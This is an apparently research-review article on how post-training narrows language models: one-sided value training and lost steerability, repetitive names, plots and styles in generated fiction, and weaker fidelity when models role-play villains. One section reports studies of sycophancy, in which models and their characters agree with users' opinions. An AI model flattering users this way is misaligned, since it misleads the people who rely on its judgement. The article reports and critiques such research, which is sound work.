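Dierking and colleagues ran the most direct test of what one-sided training does. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. The questions cover six cultural dimensions. One is comfort with uncertainty, as in the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open. The other five are deference to authority, individual versus group goals, competition versus care, long-term versus short-term aims, and indulgence versus restraint.

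For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama 3.1. They kept some questions out of training, including every question about work or family, to see whether the effects would spread to new topics.

They then measured the model's default stance and two abilities. Steerability was the share of questions on which the model followed instructions to answer from each side in turn. Recognition was the share on which it could tell which answer belonged to which side. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 on questions left out of training. The last column shows the effect of a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

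| Llama 3.1 | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both sides when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The effects were almost as strong on work and family, where the trained models took their new side by default on 99% of questions. So training on decisions about travel or schooling had changed how the models applied the underlying value, rather than just teaching them answers to specific questions.

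The loss was much milder when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two options. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full support for the requested side and 4 was neutral. When the researchers told the models to argue against their training, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so most of the prose still favored the requested side. The 0.9% in the table overstates how completely the models had lost the opposing view.

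The free answers also show that the default changes earlier than the ability to argue the other side. After 48 training steps, about three-quarters of the default's eventual shift towards the trained side had occurred, compared with less than a third of the eventual decline in that ability.

DPO produced the same two effects, but steerability depended heavily on the strength of the KL penalty. With a strong penalty (β of 2), GPT-4.1 mini still followed both sides on more than 80% of questions, compared with fewer than 25% under a weak one (β of 0.05). The default moved almost completely to the trained side in both cases. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a firm default and still keep it steerable.

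The RLHF results are less consistent. In multiple-choice tests, a weaker penalty shifted the default further and reduced steerability faster. In free writing, steerability fell with longer training, but the models with the strongest penalties ended up the least steerable. Many of the RLHF models had stopped putting much probability on either answer letter, which makes their multiple-choice scores less reliable. The researchers ran each set-up only once.

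They also simulated disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. With the weakest penalty, the models still took the majority's side by default on 93% of new questions, about the same as with unanimous raters. The reward model had learned the majority's general preference and applied it to nearly every question, including most of those whose labels had been reversed. A minority can therefore lose its influence while the reward model is being fitted, before the language model's training begins. When the split was 55 to 45, the 93% fell to 70%.

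Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided training can both give a model a fixed default and make it less steerable. Their experiments do not show that such training explains the moral profile of Claude or Gemini, and the researchers do not claim that their models resemble deployed assistants, whose training combines many objectives and values.

### Recognising the other side

A model that fails to argue for a view may be refusing, or it may no longer be able to tell what the view calls for. In these experiments, refusal explained only a small share of the failures. On most questions where a trained model did not follow instructions, it also failed to identify the answer that expressed the requested view.

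The researchers then tried to repair the fully trained Llama models by rewarding them only for recognizing which of two answers matched a description of one side. This brought steerability back to 95%, while the models' default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In free writing, the repaired models followed instructions slightly better than the original model had.

The repair had some drawbacks. Afterwards, one of the twelve models gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time, and another kept its trained default on just 35% of questions. The recognition prompts were worded much like the steering prompts, so the models may partly have learned to pay attention to that kind of instruction. The researchers do not claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability.

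A second experiment gives another reason to doubt that recognition is the whole explanation. The team repeated the SFT runs with survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The effect was similar but weaker for questions that divide atheists from Protestants. If models lost steerability because they could no longer recognise the other side, recognition should have fallen too. Recognition training still raised steerability on the political questions to 66%, so it may be a useful repair even if it doesn't reverse the original cause.

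Before any of this training, Llama gave the liberal group's answer on 82% of the political questions. A developer who starts from such a model and adds no political training would still release an assistant with a clear political default.

### A stable default and a plural one

There are good reasons to want a stable default. Someone who asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages should not get a different verdict because of a random draw. Stable answers are easier for developers to test and for the public to criticise. On questions where nearly everyone agrees, extra variety would mostly add bad advice. A default is most useful when the assistant knows nothing about the user, and Dierking and colleagues accept defaults only if context can override them. They give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

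The case for presenting several views is strongest on divisive questions. Russo and colleagues argue that people are most likely to seek advice when the right answer is unclear, and that hearing several views helps them think. An assistant that confidently gives one side's answer hides that many reasonable people would disagree. The similarity between different companies' assistants makes this worse, because a user who checks with three of them may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation when all three have inherited the same outlook.

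These aims conflict less if the default is easy to override. The strong-penalty DPO runs and the recognition repair both suggest that a model can keep a firm default and still argue the other side on request. Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, a way to set how often each view appears by default.

But steerability only helps users who know what to ask for. Someone who has never thought of a dispute in terms of loyalty is unlikely to ask for an answer based on it, so the default still determines which considerations most people hear about. Russo and colleagues suggest that a single reply could combine several moral views. That would help someone weighing a decision, but a novelist writing a villain needs a single view, argued as the villain would argue it.

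## What it costs in fiction

A model can write good stories that are all much the same. Researchers have looked for this sameness in how a story moves from sentence to sentence, in its names and settings, and in its plot. Only a few compared a model before and after post-training, so they know more about the patterns than about the causes.

### Smoother stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the training stages most closely. The researchers cut human short stories off partway and had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 continue them: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. Each version wrote five continuations from each of four cutting points, which they compared with what the human authors had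 written.

Researchers measured how evenly a story changes topic by turning each sentence into an embedding and calculating the distance between each sentence and the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. Four equal distances give 0, while distances of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6 give about 0.35. A high value means the story stays on one topic and then jumps to another.

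To measure emotion, the researchers used a classifier that gave each sentence one of 28 labels, then grouped the labels into families. The conflict family covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, and another covers surprise, curiosity, confusion and realisation. To measure style, they used embeddings designed to ignore subject matter and calculated how widely the continuations differed from one another. The table gives the results for the New Yorker stories.

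| Who continued the story | Unevenness of topic lost | Sentences showing conflict or surprise | Neutral sentences | Spread of styles (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | – | 41% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 8.0% | 79% | 13% | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 15.1% | 37% | 35% | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 22.2% | 22% | 43% | 0.49 |
| After RLVR | 22.2% | 21% | 45% | 0.52 |

The final model's average jump between topics was slightly larger than the human authors', but its jumps varied less in size. Shuffling the sentences within each continuation removed about 22% of the unevenness in the human texts and only about 6% in the final model's, so much more of the human texts' unevenness came from sentence order.

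However, unevenness is not a sign of literary quality. The amateur stories on StoryStar were slightly more uneven than those in *The New Yorker*, and the final model's continuations lost about the same amount of unevenness for both.

Training seems to have overcorrected the stories' emotional content. The base model wrote far more conflict and surprise than the human authors, SFT brought the share close to theirs, and DPO cut it to about half the human level. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly close to human levels.

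Li and colleagues argue that the final model ended up further from human emotion than the base model, so post-training does not work like a good editor. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the difference is about one percentage point. For conflict and surprise together, the final model was closer, at 20 points too low compared with 38 points too high for the base model.

The base model is also a poor basis for comparison here. Its New Yorker continuations averaged 498 words in 12 sentences, or about 41 words a sentence, compared with 16 for the human writers. The researchers sampled every version at a temperature of 1.2. At that setting the base model may often have produced disordered text, which would exaggerate both its emotional excess and its range of styles.

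The step from base to SFT also changed the prompt. The base model received only the story so far, while the later versions received it in a chat template with an instruction to finish the story in the same tone, style and voice. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of training, the researchers gave the base model the instruction as plain text. The instruction alone cut the spread of styles on New Yorker stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. The SFT version scored 0.52, so the prompt accounted for more than nine-tenths of the apparent drop between base and SFT.

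The instruction had the opposite effect on topic shifts. It raised the base model's unevenness from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human value of 0.101, while the final model scored 0.079. Post-training therefore seems to account for nearly all the loss of unevenness, including some that the table does not show.

SFT, DPO and RLVR all used the same kind of prompt, which makes the comparison between them cleaner. The spread among the five continuations of a single opening fell to 83% of the base model's level after SFT, then to 37% after DPO. This test also avoids comparing one model with many human authors. It suggests that most of the loss of stylistic variety came at DPO, whereas in the smaller Olmo 3 most of the loss of variety in story meaning came at SFT.

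The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whatever it was continuing, even though it was told to match the original. On a measure of distance between two sets of styles, human stories from different sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations were at most 0.01 apart. Differences in conflict and surprise between sources shrank by 81%, and differences in unevenness shrank by 62%.

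This common style suits some stories better than others. With each training stage up to DPO, the continuations of New Yorker stories moved further from the originals in style, but those of the workshop stories moved closer, from a distance of 0.088 for the base model to 0.018 for the final one. The assistant may therefore be better than its base model at imitating straightforward popular fiction but worse at imitating literary fiction.

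Li and colleagues also compared the base model with the finished assistant in three other model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Conflict, surprise and the unevenness of topic shifts fell in all three families for every source of stories. The results for style were more mixed. None of these measurements involved readers, and the researchers make no claim about the quality of the stories.

### Repeated names and settings

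Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that described authors who differed in education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeatedly used the same subjects and names such as Amara, whichever author the prompt described. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause, but the study had no base model for comparison.

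Current models do the same, and the effect is extreme when the request is completely open. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character called Elias in 26.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

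The name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, so human fiction does not explain its frequency. The name is also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining text. It is more common in the stories used for Olmo 3's post-training, where it occurs 53 times per million words, but it occurs 2,428 times per million in the generated stories.

Hamilton and Mimno searched all 78,958 of those post-training stories. At least one of the 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They ran no training experiment, and they conclude that frequency in the data cannot by itself explain the result. They suggest that training may have steered the model away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice,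 but they did not test this. Later papers overstate the evidence when they cite it as having traced the lighthouse stories to their source.

A test of the preference data would have to count lighthouses in the rejected answers too, because DPO makes lighthouses more likely only if they are more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses are equally common in both, DPO does not directly make the model more likely to write about them.

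The 3.8% overall share may also be the wrong comparison. Many of the training stories are fan fiction, presumably written in response to requests for particular characters. When a user types only "Write a story", the model may draw mostly on what it learned from similarly open requests. The stories with the 11 words were concentrated among generic fiction, so their share of the relevant examples could be much higher than 3.8%.

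What happens when a user bans the favourite names? Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested this and other remedies on 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. They measured repetition as the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. If a name belongs to cᵢ of the N characters, that chance is

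Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

Under ordinary prompts, the chance averaged 7.3%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names cut the chance to about 1.6%, but the models began repeating other names. One Gemma model used Hemlock 44 times. Another version of Gemma, already trained to avoid overused phrases, used Fitzwilliam 51 times.

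Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because reducing repetition in one place increases it in another. The increase was much smaller than the reduction, though. Repetition of the original favourite names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, while repetition of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

The ban also made the names stranger. The share of characters with a first name found in official name registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 did worst. It had rarely named its characters before, but once it had a list of names to avoid, it used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. An instruction for a single story cannot prevent this repetition, because the model has no record of the names it used in other stories.

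### Tidy plots and recycled events

Plots are harder to change than names once a story is written. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that five current assistants wrote from the same premises. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, and a language model scored each one on 304 features, most of which concern the author's choices about plot, time and character.

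| Feature | Human stories | Assistants' stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Ends in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion shown through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |

The assistants typically followed a single plotline in chronological order and then explained what the story meant. Human authors used more flashbacks and left more endings ambiguous. A classifier using features of plot and structure, but not style, separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. Rewriting clichés and purple prose in 278 of Gemini's stories lowered the score for those stories by only 1.6 points.

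The table shows contrasts that separate the two groups well, so it overstates how much the stories differ overall. Russell and colleagues also measured how far stories spread around their group's average. The human stories spread only 22% further than a typical assistant's, which seems modest when comparing many authors with one program. However, each story had its own premise, which would have forced some variety on the assistants. All the models had already been post-trained as assistants, so the results cannot show how much of the tidiness came from post-training.

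The figures on bodily sensation complicate the finding that post-training mutes emotion. Human authors named feelings outright in 29% of their stories, and the assistants in 8%. An emotion classifier may miss a character's anger if an assistant writes that her chest tightened where a human author would have written that she was furious. Li and colleagues argue that their classifier's mistakes affect human and machine text equally, but that assumption would fail if the two express emotion differently.

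To test whether models reuse plot events, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 used a bakery as a landmark.

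For a larger test, the researchers scored each event in 100 human stories and in matching stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3. They stopped a story at each point j before the event, had a model write 20 alternative continuations from there, and counted the share pⱼ that contained a similar event. The score is a weighted average:

Σ 0.9ʲ · (−log pⱼ) / Σ 0.9ʲ

An event that appears in half of the continuations contributes 0.69, and an event that appears in only one of 20 contributes 3.0. Repetition is weighted more heavily when the model has seen less of the story, because the context explains less of the repetition.

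Events in human stories scored much higher. Llama 3's events scored low even when GPT-4 wrote the alternatives. Switching to GPT-4 raised their scores by only 0.6 on television plots and 1.6 on stories from an online forum, while the gap between Llama 3 and the human authors was more than 6. The two companies' models therefore shared many plot ideas.

The size of the gap is uncertain. In the researchers' own example, an event that appears in none of the 20 continuations scores 13.82, as if it had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing. Yet an event with a 3% chance would be absent from all 20 more than half the time. The researchers also restricted the continuations to each model's more probable wording, which makes them more repetitive. No people wrote alternative continuations, so the study didn't measure how often human authors would have repeated one another.

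### Writing with an assistant

Many writers use a model for ideas and write the story themselves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this by letting some writers get story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But the stories were also more similar to one another than stories people wrote alone.

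Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. Suppose ten writers each have an idea rated five out of ten, and a model offers all of them the same idea, rated seven. Each writer does better by taking the model's idea, but if all ten do, an anthology of their work will contain ten versions of one story.

Other experiments have found the same loss of variety in other kinds of work. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) studied argumentative essays in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* and found, according to Xu and colleagues, that people who wrote with a model produced a less diverse set of essays as a group. Xu and colleagues also describe an idea-generation experiment in which each person's ideas were as varied with a model's help as without it, but different people's ideas were more alike.

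The benefit to the individual seems less dependable. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* reports that an unrestricted model partner made people more creative on simple tasks but less creative on complex ones, because they became fixed on its suggestions. It also warns that no single mechanism is known to link this fixation to the loss of variety across a group. Writing a novel is far more complex than writing a short story, so the gains Doshi and Hauser found may not carry over to novels.

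The loss of variety may also depend on how people use the model. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that a suitable division of work can keep the gains without this loss. A model that supplies the premise probably influences a story more than one that comments on a finished draft. None of this shows that post-training causes the loss, since a base model that gave every writer the same idea would have the same effect.

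### Judging one story and judging many

Post-training makes a story more likely to stay on its subject and reach an ending, which most users would want to keep. An AI judge nearly always preferred the smaller Olmo 3's finished assistants to its base model, and Li and colleagues describe the final model's continuations as coherent and readable. There is less human evidence on this comparison, because Doshi and Hauser's readers compared stories people wrote with and without a model's help, not stories a model wrote before and after post-training.

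Preference training doesn't directly measure repetition across stories. The reward model gives a lighthouse story the same score whether the language model has written one or ten thousand. If both stories in a comparison are set in a lighthouse, the setting can't affect which one wins. If only one is, the rater may prefer it because it seems charming or familiar.

A rater who sees a single story cannot notice that it repeats elements of other stories. If half of all stories contain a lighthouse, as in Hamilton and Mimno's collection, a reader who picks five at random has about an 80% chance of finding a lighthouse in at least two of them.

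One method that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested in a small experiment counts the names a model has used and steers it away from frequent ones. This cut the chance of a shared name by 95%. Three readers, including the first author, then compared 12 pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each story. They found the new names more natural in six of the eight pairs where they reached a decision, but judged the story written without the method more creative in seven of ten. Neither result was statistically significant, though with so few pairs the comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference. Readers also had little reason to object to an overused name such as Elias when they were seeing it for the first time.

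Readers can sense some kinds of sameness from a single story. Xu and colleagues asked four people to rate how surprising they found each of 159 passages in stories by Llama 3. Passages tended to seem less surprising when their events recurred in many alternative continuations, with a correlation of 0.55. A reader can guess from the situation that a policeman will give directions, but can't tell from one story that the bakery on the corner has appeared in many others.

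Raters could notice this uniformity if they compared sets of stories, such as five from each of two models, instead of single stories, but that would take much more reading. A parent who wants one bedtime story isn't harmed if thousands of other parents get the same lighthouse keeper. The repetition may already affect regular readers of self-published novels. Russell and colleagues report that a detection program classed nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 such novels on Amazon as largely machine-written. Even if the program was wrong about some of them, someone who buys a dozen such books a year could well find a character named Elias in more than one.

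## What it costs in role-play and character simulation

In role-play, a model speaks as one character in a conversation with a user, often over many exchanges. People do this for entertainment, game developers use it for characters who talk to players, and some researchers use it to simulate survey respondents. The usual test is character fidelity, which is how well a character's speech, actions and thoughts fit the traits in its description. Training a model to be helpful, honest and agreeable could lower fidelity most for characters who are none of those things.

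### Playing the villain

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called Moral RolePlay to measure this. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort characters from a large collection of fictional scenes into four moral levels and label their traits. Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables* is a moral paragon, for example, and the boy king Joffrey Baratheon is a villain. They then picked 800 characters, 200 from each level. For each character, they gave the models a profile and a scene and told them they were expert actors playing the part.

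Language-model raters listed every inconsistency between the performance and the character's traits, and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5 D − 0.1 Dₘ + 0.15 T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the largest of them and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates longer performances, which have more room for mistakes. The table shows the average over all the models.

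| Moral level | Share of the source collection | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Most of the decline occurs between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Selfishness alone therefore lowers the score almost as much as malice does.

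One scene shows how the scoring works. Maeve, a scheming queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of an equally suspicious king. In GLM-4.6's version, the rater found one fault with Maeve, a reckless provocation (severity 4). In Claude Opus 4.1's version, the rater found that she gave away vital information (severity 5) and lost her composure (severity 3). The published example doesn't include the number of turns, but if she spoke six times in each version, she would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5 in GLM-4.6's and 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 in Claude's.

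Average scores fall by 0.59 from paragons to villains, a modest decline that is consistent across models. Under the scoring formula, this is roughly the deduction for one additional fault of the lowest severity. Speaking four fewer times would lower a score by about the same amount, so a terse villain could lose points without acting out of character.

Claude's version of the scene failed because it was too crude, replacing a battle of wits with a shouting match in which the king made physical threats. Yi and colleagues saw this often, and suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than ordinary aggression. Some of the villains that were easiest to portray fit this account. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, drew an average deduction of 1.29, compared with 3.88 for the hardest villain, a paranoid and withdrawn killer in *The Alienist*.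 But Old Whateley, a manipulative character from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, drew an even lower deduction of 1.11.

The researchers conclude that models do worst on traits that conflict with being helpful and honest, particularly deceit and manipulation. Their figures support this better for deceit than for manipulation. Deceitful villains had an average deduction of 3.54, close to the 3.55 for hypocritical villains, the highest on the team's list of difficult villain traits. Manipulative villains averaged 3.39, less than ambitious villains (3.51) and loyal ones (3.74). Loyal paragons averaged 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists.

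It is not obvious why safety training would discourage loyalty. Kirgis found that models rate disloyalty leniently, and perhaps they play loyal characters badly for the same reason, but nobody has tested that connection. These comparisons are also uncertain because they include only 23 loyal and 26 deceitful villains.

The main pattern held in two checks. Switching the prompt between "you are playing the role of" and "you are the character" changed the average at each level by at most 0.06. Having models reason before they replied didn't help. Across seven models that can run with or without reasoning, villains averaged 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

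### Is safety training the cause?

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they tested only models already trained as assistants, including GLM-4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A base model might also play heroes better than villains, so without that comparison the results can't show what post-training changed.

The researchers' indirect evidence is a ranking of 18 model versions by their villain scores. The Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-trained, ranked between 10th and 16th, despite being near the top of a public leaderboard for general chat. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 came last. The ranking also reflects general role-play skill, so a fairer measure is how far each model's score falls from paragons to villains. With reasoning off, it fell by 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.72 for Grok 4 Fast, 0.71 for Qwen3-Max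 and 0.59 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's drop was the largest of these, but by only 0.03.

Another possible cause is that the training data contained few villains. They make up only 2.6% of the source collection and may be similarly rare in pretraining text. But rarity can't easily explain the largest drop, because the models played egoists much worse than paragons even though egoists are more common in the collection.

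*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) provides better evidence about training. Jun, Choi and colleagues wrote detailed profiles for 211 characters, about half of them immoral, and tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. Some characters came from well-known films and series, and others were new. Neither the format of the profile nor whether the model already knew the character made much difference. Every model scored lower when playing immoral characters, both in single interview questions and in longer scenes with three characters.

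The interview result partly reflects how the test is scored. One of the five components of the score is for controlling toxicity, and a model that plays a villain convincingly may rightly score low on it.

For the longer scenes, the researchers compared a model after SFT with the next version after DPO. The table separates scenes with at most one immoral character from those with two or three.

| Score | Mostly moral, after SFT | Mostly moral, after DPO | Mostly immoral, after SFT | Mostly immoral, after DPO |
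|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity | 15.9 | 16.7 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| Human-likeness | 10.8 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Story quality | 32.5 | 46.1 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Average | 19.7 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 17.8 |

DPO improved the stories for both kinds of cast, but it cut character fidelity almost in half when most of the characters were immoral and raised it slightly when most were moral. A user might therefore find that the later model tells better stories but plays villains less faithfully. The average rose for both groups, so looking only at that would hide the drop in fidelity.

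This is fairly direct evidence that preference training can make a model worse at playing immoral characters. It doesn't show that safety examples were responsible, since DPO also trains a model to be clear, agreeable and thorough. Some of the gap in average scores was already present after SFT, and the comparison did not include a base model.

Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones while keeping their personal details. This lowered scores for the longer scenes by 20 to 22 points in two large models, but rewriting immoral characters as moral raised them by only 2 to 3 points. If only morality mattered, the two changes should be closer in size. Reversing a character's values may also make the profile less coherent, which would increase the drop and reduce the gain. Changing only one value-laden part of the profile, such as the character's motivations, still produced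 about half the effect of a full rewrite, so values do seem to matter.

### Agreeable characters and fading ones

Characters who aren't villains can also sound like the assistant. One possible sign is agreement with the user, which preference training tends to increase. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character responded to 4,950 opinions that ended with a question such as "Don't you agree?" In nine models, characters with more agreeable personalities agreed more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B.

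In fiction, an agreeable character should agree more than a disagreeable one, so the correlation is partly a sign that the model is playing its characters well. If the assistant's habits were overriding the characters, even those written as confrontational critics would agree too much. The researchers treat the correlation as a risk, which it would be in a tutor or a therapist.

Characters agreed less often than the default assistant in nine of the 13 models. Llama 3.1 8B agreed 36% of the time as the default assistant and 5% in character. Assigning a character may therefore reduce sycophancy, although Gemma 3 1B, one of the exceptions, agreed 37% of the time as the default assistant and 59% in character. Shah and colleagues classified replies by matching keywords and patterns, which could miss agreement that a character expresses in slang or through a story.

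Long conversations provide clearer evidence that models return to the assistant persona. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 exchanges each, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in the WildChat dataset. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the dialogues and made ordinary requests in the other half, such as for a recipe or a four-day plan for Lyon.

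The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points and asked the same test questions each time to see how the answers changed. The characters gradually lost their style and their knowledge of their backgrounds, and broke character more often. This happened faster when the user made ordinary requests. A Socratic tutor, for example, may start by asking the student questions and end up explaining the answers.

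On a personality questionnaire, the characters' answers moved towards those the same model gave with no character at all, rather than becoming random or confused. By the end, there were also about 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing the model in character from the model without one. The characters faded less in larger models, but some fading occurred even in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The characters eventually give way to the assistant, but assistant training may not be the cause. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the character description, which appears only once, at the start. The description was still available to the models, since all the dialogues fitted within their memory limits. A base model might lose a character just as quickly but drift into some other voice. In that case, post-training would determine which voice replaces the character, not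 how quickly the character fades.

The dialogues were also artificial because the users' questions were fixed in advance. A real user who noticed that Lestat had started to sound like an assistant could remind the model which character it was playing.

### What stays active in character

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the assistant inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature may correspond to a topic, a tone or a habit such as offering help. To find out what a feature does, the researchers strengthened or suppressed it while the model wrote and looked at how the text changed.

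The study examined Gemma 3 4B in three situations: answering as itself, playing a character, and writing a story about characters. The role-play characters were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. In the first two situations, the model replied to a user's emotional message. The role-play prompt added only a short line, such as "You are" followed by the role.

Several features linked to the assistant stayed active in role-play. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for every character, including the dog. Another, which makes the model describe itself as an artificial system, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the character. When the model wrote stories, all the features for the assistant's habits and identity except this second one were almost always inactive.

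Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-play character is the assistant with something added, while a character in a story is not. This would help explain why a role-play character gradually reverts to the assistant, which is still partly active. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that playing a role moves a model's activations along the Assistant Axis by varying amounts.

The comparison between role-play and stories has a weakness. In role-play, a distressed user was speaking to the character, while in the story condition the user asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion, so nobody needed comforting. The validation feature may therefore reflect the user's message more than who is speaking. A fairer test would have the model write a story in which one character confides in another.

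The characters were also harmless, and their descriptions were very short. A kind English teacher probably should validate a student's feelings, so an active feature isn't necessarily a fault. The results would be stronger evidence that assistant training harms role-play if the same features stayed active in a cold or deceitful character with a detailed profile. The researchers confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, which is also a small model.

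They also found two features that seem to mark immersion in a character. The first was active in 91% to 100% of the samples for each role-play character, but in only 8% of those where the model answered as itself. When the researchers suppressed both features, the writing sounded like an assistant trying to play a character. The second feature was also active in 23% of the assistant's ordinary replies to some stressed users, and the model sometimes became theatrical, adding stage directions nobody had asked for.

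### Characters who know too much

Role-play can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with niceness, such as when a model gives a character knowledge the character could not have. Suppose two mechanics in a game talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in the warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. If a companion then asks about the conversation, the character should have no idea what it was about, but the reply the model writes mentions the mirror.

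Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested this with 480 scenes. Each has a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact, so that the mirror in the warehouse might become an envelope in the parking lot. Lucky guesses should name the twin's fact about as often as the real one. The measure subtracts one from the other:

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the twin's fact

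If 80% of replies mention the mirror or the warehouse and 5% mention the envelope or the parking lot, net use is 75 percentage points.

Across 11 open models, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Characters also used information from hidden actions and private messages. In one test, when choosing where to search, they tended to pick the place named in a message they had never received or speech they had never heard.

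When asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly at least 87% of the time, but the leak was just as large in the scenes where they answered correctly. In one reply, the character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the parking lot from the foreign speech.

Assistant training could be a cause, since a model trained to answer questions fully might reveal whatever it knows when someone asks. The leak was larger, at 82 points, when the companion asked what had been said. But it was still 53 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, which a simple "no" would have answered completely.

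Zhang offers a different explanation, based on pretraining. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that a character fails to notice, so a model learns to continue scenes as someone who knows everything. When the models wrote the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character, they leaked nearly as much. This fits the explanation, but the models had been post-trained in both cases, so only a test on a base model could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

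The best commercial assistants mostly avoid the problem, which suggests that further training can help. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most one point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most about five. They still passed on facts the character was entitled to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a leak of 26 points for unknown languages with little reasoning and 3 points with more.

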